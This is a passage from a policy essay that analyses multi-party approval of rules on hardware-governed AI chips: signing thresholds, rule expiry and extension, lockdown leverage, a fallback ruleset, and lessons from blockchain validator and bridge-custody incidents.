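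Jointly controlled chips would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding parts to existing chips could be quicker, but would probably give weaker protection.

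### Aarne and Petrie's approver design

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for sharing control. The approvers would be major states or groups of states, each with a private key for signing. Every chip would receive the matching public keys during assembly so that it could check the signatures.

All the approvers must sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, for example three months, which the chip measures with its own clock. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a smaller fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the old ones. A chip with neither new rules nor an extension locks down.

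Suppose five approvers issue rules that expire on 31 March. Four want a stricter limit on training, but the fifth refuses to sign. The stricter limit fails, but any three of the five can extend the old rules until the end of June, so the fifth approver can't shut down anyone's chips.

Aarne and Petrie require every approver to sign new rules because they want the rules to reflect real agreement about risks, not one group's political aims. But the approver most willing to take risks then determines how strict the rules can be, and each additional approver slows negotiations. Aarne and Petrie therefore assume a small group, in which smaller states might share a seat.

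Expiry forces owners to install new rules instead of keeping old ones indefinitely. The first versions might last only a month, so that approvers could correct mistakes quickly.

Extensions also create an opportunity to cheat. All five approvers might sign the stricter limit, and three of them might then secretly extend the old rules for their own data centres. The chips there would have no way to detect that newer rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could report which version they are running, but a state could claim to have lost some of its chips in transit. Another remedy is to keep each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions, though they leave the details to further research.

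### How many approvers can pass or block a change?

The main alternative is a vote in which any k of n signatures are enough. Some states could have more votes than others, and large companies might bargain for votes too. Different decisions could have different thresholds. Petrie and Aarne suggest a simple majority for adjusting a number within a fixed range and a larger majority for replacing the whole system.

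The table assumes one vote each. A majority means more than half, and two thirds means at least two thirds.

| Approvers | Majority: pass / block | Two thirds: pass / block | Unanimity: pass / block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 1 |
| 5 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 2 | 5 / 1 |
| 9 | 5 / 5 | 6 / 4 | 9 / 1 |

Small differences in the wording of an approval rule matter in groups of this size. With three approvers, "at least two thirds" requires two approvals, the same as a majority, while "more than two thirds" requires all three and so gives everyone a veto.

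Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs n − k votes to block new rules by itself, but it actually needs n − k + 1. If six of nine votes are enough to pass a change, a bloc that accepts three votes does not get a veto, because the other six can still sign. Their formula would also mean that no votes are needed to block a change under unanimity, when the correct number is one.

They doubt that major states would accept a vote they could lose. A winning coalition could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one rival used, perhaps because of a political dispute or to make a leading AI developer share its technology. Major states would therefore bargain for enough votes to block, so each one's approval would in effect be required. A state might still accept a k-of-n vote as protection against another state becoming too powerful, if it couldn't predict which state that would be.

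Voting would be safer if the chips could reject unfair rules. David Dalrymple, who developed the original idea for flexHEGs, wanted each ruleset to limit what later ones could contain. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says this is probably infeasible in early versions, because someone would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to recognise one. A simpler restriction would allow only changes that make the rules more permissive, but then approvers couldn't tighten the rules in response to a newly discovered danger.

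Petrie and Aarne's design allows an update to change who approves later updates, which suggests another danger. If six of nine signatures were enough for such a change, six approvers could permanently remove the other three, much as Steem's new block producers removed the freeze that had restrained Justin Sun. Requiring unanimity to change the list of approvers would be a sensible precaution, even if a smaller number could approve everything else.

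### Two approvers against a third

A veto over new rules does not protect a state from the threat of a lockdown. Suppose A, B and C are the only approvers and their current rules expire in 90 days. New rules need all three signatures, and an extension needs two. A and B refuse to sign anything until C shares its best AI models. C can't extend the rules alone, so if it refuses to share them, every governed chip stops after 90 days.

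A and B's own chips would stop too, so their threat is believable only if they would lose less than C, perhaps because C depends more on AI or because A and B have older chips that need no approval. Aarne and Petrie also consider an approver that has bypassed the controls on its own chips. It could gain a further advantage by letting everyone else's chips lock.

Changing the number of signatures needed for an extension only lowers one risk by raising another. Aarne and Petrie describe this trade-off in words, and the figures follow from their rules.

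| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers who can force a lockdown | Approvers who can secretly keep the old rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

If there were nine approvers and an extension needed five signatures, either form of abuse would take five approvers. A larger group therefore protects better against small coalitions, although it would find it harder to agree on new rules.

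The extension rule also helps when an approver can't sign on time. If each of nine approvers has a 5% chance of missing the deadline, independently of the others, a renewal that needs all nine signatures fails 37% of the time, while one that needs five fails about once in 30,000 times.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some people might welcome the power to force a lockdown. A group of approvers could use it to demand stronger safety measures or a fairer division of AI's benefits. This power would also mean that advanced AI development could continue only with every major party's consent.

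### The fallback ruleset

Chips could revert to a baseline ruleset instead of locking down. The ruleset would allow any calculation on a small enough group of chips with a slow enough connection to the outside. It could also allow specific tasks that the authorities had permanently approved, such as running a model known to be safe. Aarne and Petrie compare the ruleset to a bill of rights.

In the three-approver example, C's companies could keep using approved models after the deadline, but its developers couldn't train advanced new ones. A and B would have much less to threaten C with. A generous enough baseline might make extensions unnecessary and k-of-n voting more acceptable. But Aarne and Petrie expect major states to still refuse to risk an indefinite ban on advanced AI research.

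The baseline would also be difficult to get right. Approvers couldn't force owners to install a corrected version, so a loophole might remain open for as long as the chips were in use. Permanent approval of a model would be just as hard to withdraw if the model later proved dangerous. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline could perhaps be added later.

They also consider agreements without enforced rules, under which chips would only prove what they had computed and states would respond to violations by other means. They think such agreements would probably be more stable, because a state that discovered cheating could immediately stop complying too. This arrangement would also remove most of the danger from shared keys, since no approver could use a signature to stop another state's chips.

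### Validators and approvers compared

The table compares validators with approvers under the design that enforces rules. The verdicts are inferences from the blockchain cases, not findings from research on chips.

| Point of comparison | Validators | Approvers | How the record makes chip control look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying, renting or delegating keys | People can buy stake or attract other owners' tokens | A treaty would name the holders | Safer |
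| Number of holders | Many keys, but few large holders | Perhaps three to nine | Riskier |
| Motives | Mainly profit | Mainly security | Neither |
| Visibility | Votes are public | Signatures could stay secret | Riskier |
| Penalties | Slashing for contradictory votes | Retaliation by other states | Riskier |
| Leaving | Users can copy the ledger | A state would need other chips | Riskier |
| Speed of joint action | Sometimes minutes | Probably weeks or months | Neither |

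Ethereum's many keys hide how much of the stake a few large holders control, but Lido's rise towards a third of it took more than a year and was visible on the ledger. If six of nine approvers had to sign, a government that gained influence over three others would have a veto that the treaty didn't give it, and there might be no public sign of the change. Requiring unanimity for new rules limits this danger, because a single independent approver can refuse, but hidden influence would still matter for extensions.

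Motives are harder to compare. Validators usually lose money if their network fails, which discourages sabotage. A state might accept a large economic loss to hold back a rival, but it might also fear the consequences of an uncontrolled AI race. Aarne and Petrie model two rivals that value continued cooperation at 1, winning such a race at U, and either defeat or catastrophe at 0. A state gains by breaking the agreement first only if

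U × (1 − d) × p > 1

where d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and p is the chance that the first to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. When U is 1.5 and d is 10%, p must be above 74%. When U is 2, 56% is enough. The result therefore depends heavily on how much states want to win, which the behaviour of validators can't reveal. The model also treats defeat by a rival as equal to catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie consider unrealistic. If defeat is less bad than that, breaking the agreement becomes more tempting.

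Secretly extending old rules resembles casting contradictory votes on Ethereum, because in both cases the same parties endorse two incompatible versions. But Ethereum's votes are public, while an extension could reach a chip by any route, even without an internet connection, so the other approvers might never see it. Petrie and Aarne note that a signature is easy to prove once someone has a copy. A state would probably need evidence from every device holding its key to prove that it had not signed something.

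Approvers would also have no deposit to lose. Retaliation by other states could do them far more harm than slashing, but governments would have to agree that a violation had occurred and accept some harm themselves. The difference from Ethereum is smaller when approvers merely refuse to sign, because Ethereum hardly punishes validators that briefly stop signing either. Like Ethereum's inactivity leak, the extension rule would let the others carry on.

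Leaving would be much harder for a state than it was for the Steem users who started Hive. A state's existing chips would still require the old approvers' signatures, so it would have to replace the chips or break their protection. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state with its own chip industry could leave gradually by making chips without the controls, which would give the others time to react. But no state has a complete domestic supply chain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes denying advanced chips to states without internationally certified AI regulation. Under that proposal, a state that left could also lose its suppliers. These obstacles make an agreement more durable, but they would also trap a state that the other approvers treated unfairly.

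Validators on Hyperliquid closed a market two minutes after the trigger. Governments would rarely agree so quickly, and an operator with a three-month licence could ignore new rules until the licence expired. Slow approval would make hasty abuse less likely but would also delay urgent repairs. Approvers can cause a lockdown without agreeing on new rules, simply by doing nothing until the deadline.

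### The case against the comparison

The strongest objection to applying these lessons is that nobody can buy a named state's vote on a market. Lido attracted deposits, Bitmine bought ether, and Neutron's attacker bought enough tokens to win a vote. Under a treaty with fixed votes, an approver couldn't gain a larger share of the votes by spending more or by offering customers a better return. The economies of scale that favour large staking companies would have no effect on who held the keys.

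Governments also differ from the start-ups that ran many of the failed bridges. They have long experience of guarding secret keys, and Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to search for violations. Rival governments have strong reasons to stay independent of each other. If the United States and China each had a veto, it would be hard to imagine either letting the other sign on its behalf, as Axie DAO let Sky Mavis do.

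This objection rules out most of the evidence about markets, but it is weaker for approvers that represent several states. A bloc with one seat must decide who keeps its key and who may order a signature, so its members would be delegating their power, much as token owners do. If one member's officials ran the bloc's signing office, that member might be able to sign before the others objected. The treaty would still list the bloc as the approver, so that member's control would be as hard to see as the shared account behind Multichain's 21 nodes.

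### The case for the comparison

A party can also gain control without a market, through custody, shared suppliers or outside pressure. The bridge thefts are especially relevant because the groups meant to share control were about as small as those in the chip proposals.

Even requiring unanimous approval would give little protection against stolen keys if all the approvers kept their keys in devices of the same design, because one flaw could expose every key. Aarne and Petrie's remedy for secret extensions is to put each key inside a guarantee processor, which could create this weakness unless the approvers used different designs.

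The approvers also all depend on the chips themselves. A factory could load the wrong public keys or add a hidden way around the signature check, and it would then be useless for the approvers to guard their own keys carefully. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. Aarne and Petrie take the danger of hidden flaws seriously, and mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

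If the approvers formed two hostile blocs, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock whenever the processors' outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. The arrangement would prevent either bloc from secretly loosening the rules on its own, but it would also add another veto, because either bloc could lock the device by changing its processor's output. Ronin made the same trade-off when it raised its threshold after the theft.

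Approvers would also need separate ways to check what they were signing. Bybit's signers kept their own keys but all relied on the same altered display. If one company wrote the firmware and every government relied on its description, nine signatures might amount to only one check. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that controls belonging to one vendor or one country could reproduce the imbalance of power they were supposed to correct. It recommends multilateral authorisation and open standards, which would let different companies supply compatible hardware. Without open standards, joint signatures would leave the supplier's power intact.

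Outside pressure could influence an approver even if it kept perfect control of its key. On Ethereum, US sanctions led one dominant relay to filter most blocks for a time, without any agreement among validators. States also pressure one another. The Match Act, one of the bills attached to the US defence bill, would require American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). An ally with an approver's key might face similar demands about when to sign.

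Chip suppliers are also exposed to government pressure. In November 2026, Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, 11 days after he resigned. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that President Donald Trump had lobbied the company's board directly. The dispute had nothing to do with chip keys, but it is an example of a government trying to influence the management of the leading AI chip company.

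The evidence is stronger for some of these risks than for others. Ronin and Multichain are close precedents for poor custody, and Bybit is a close precedent for reliance on a shared supplier. The sanctions on Tornado Cash are a weaker guide to how approvers would respond to political pressure, because validators could use a filtering relay and lose almost nothing. An approver that gave in to another state would give up some of its own security, so it would have much more reason to resist.
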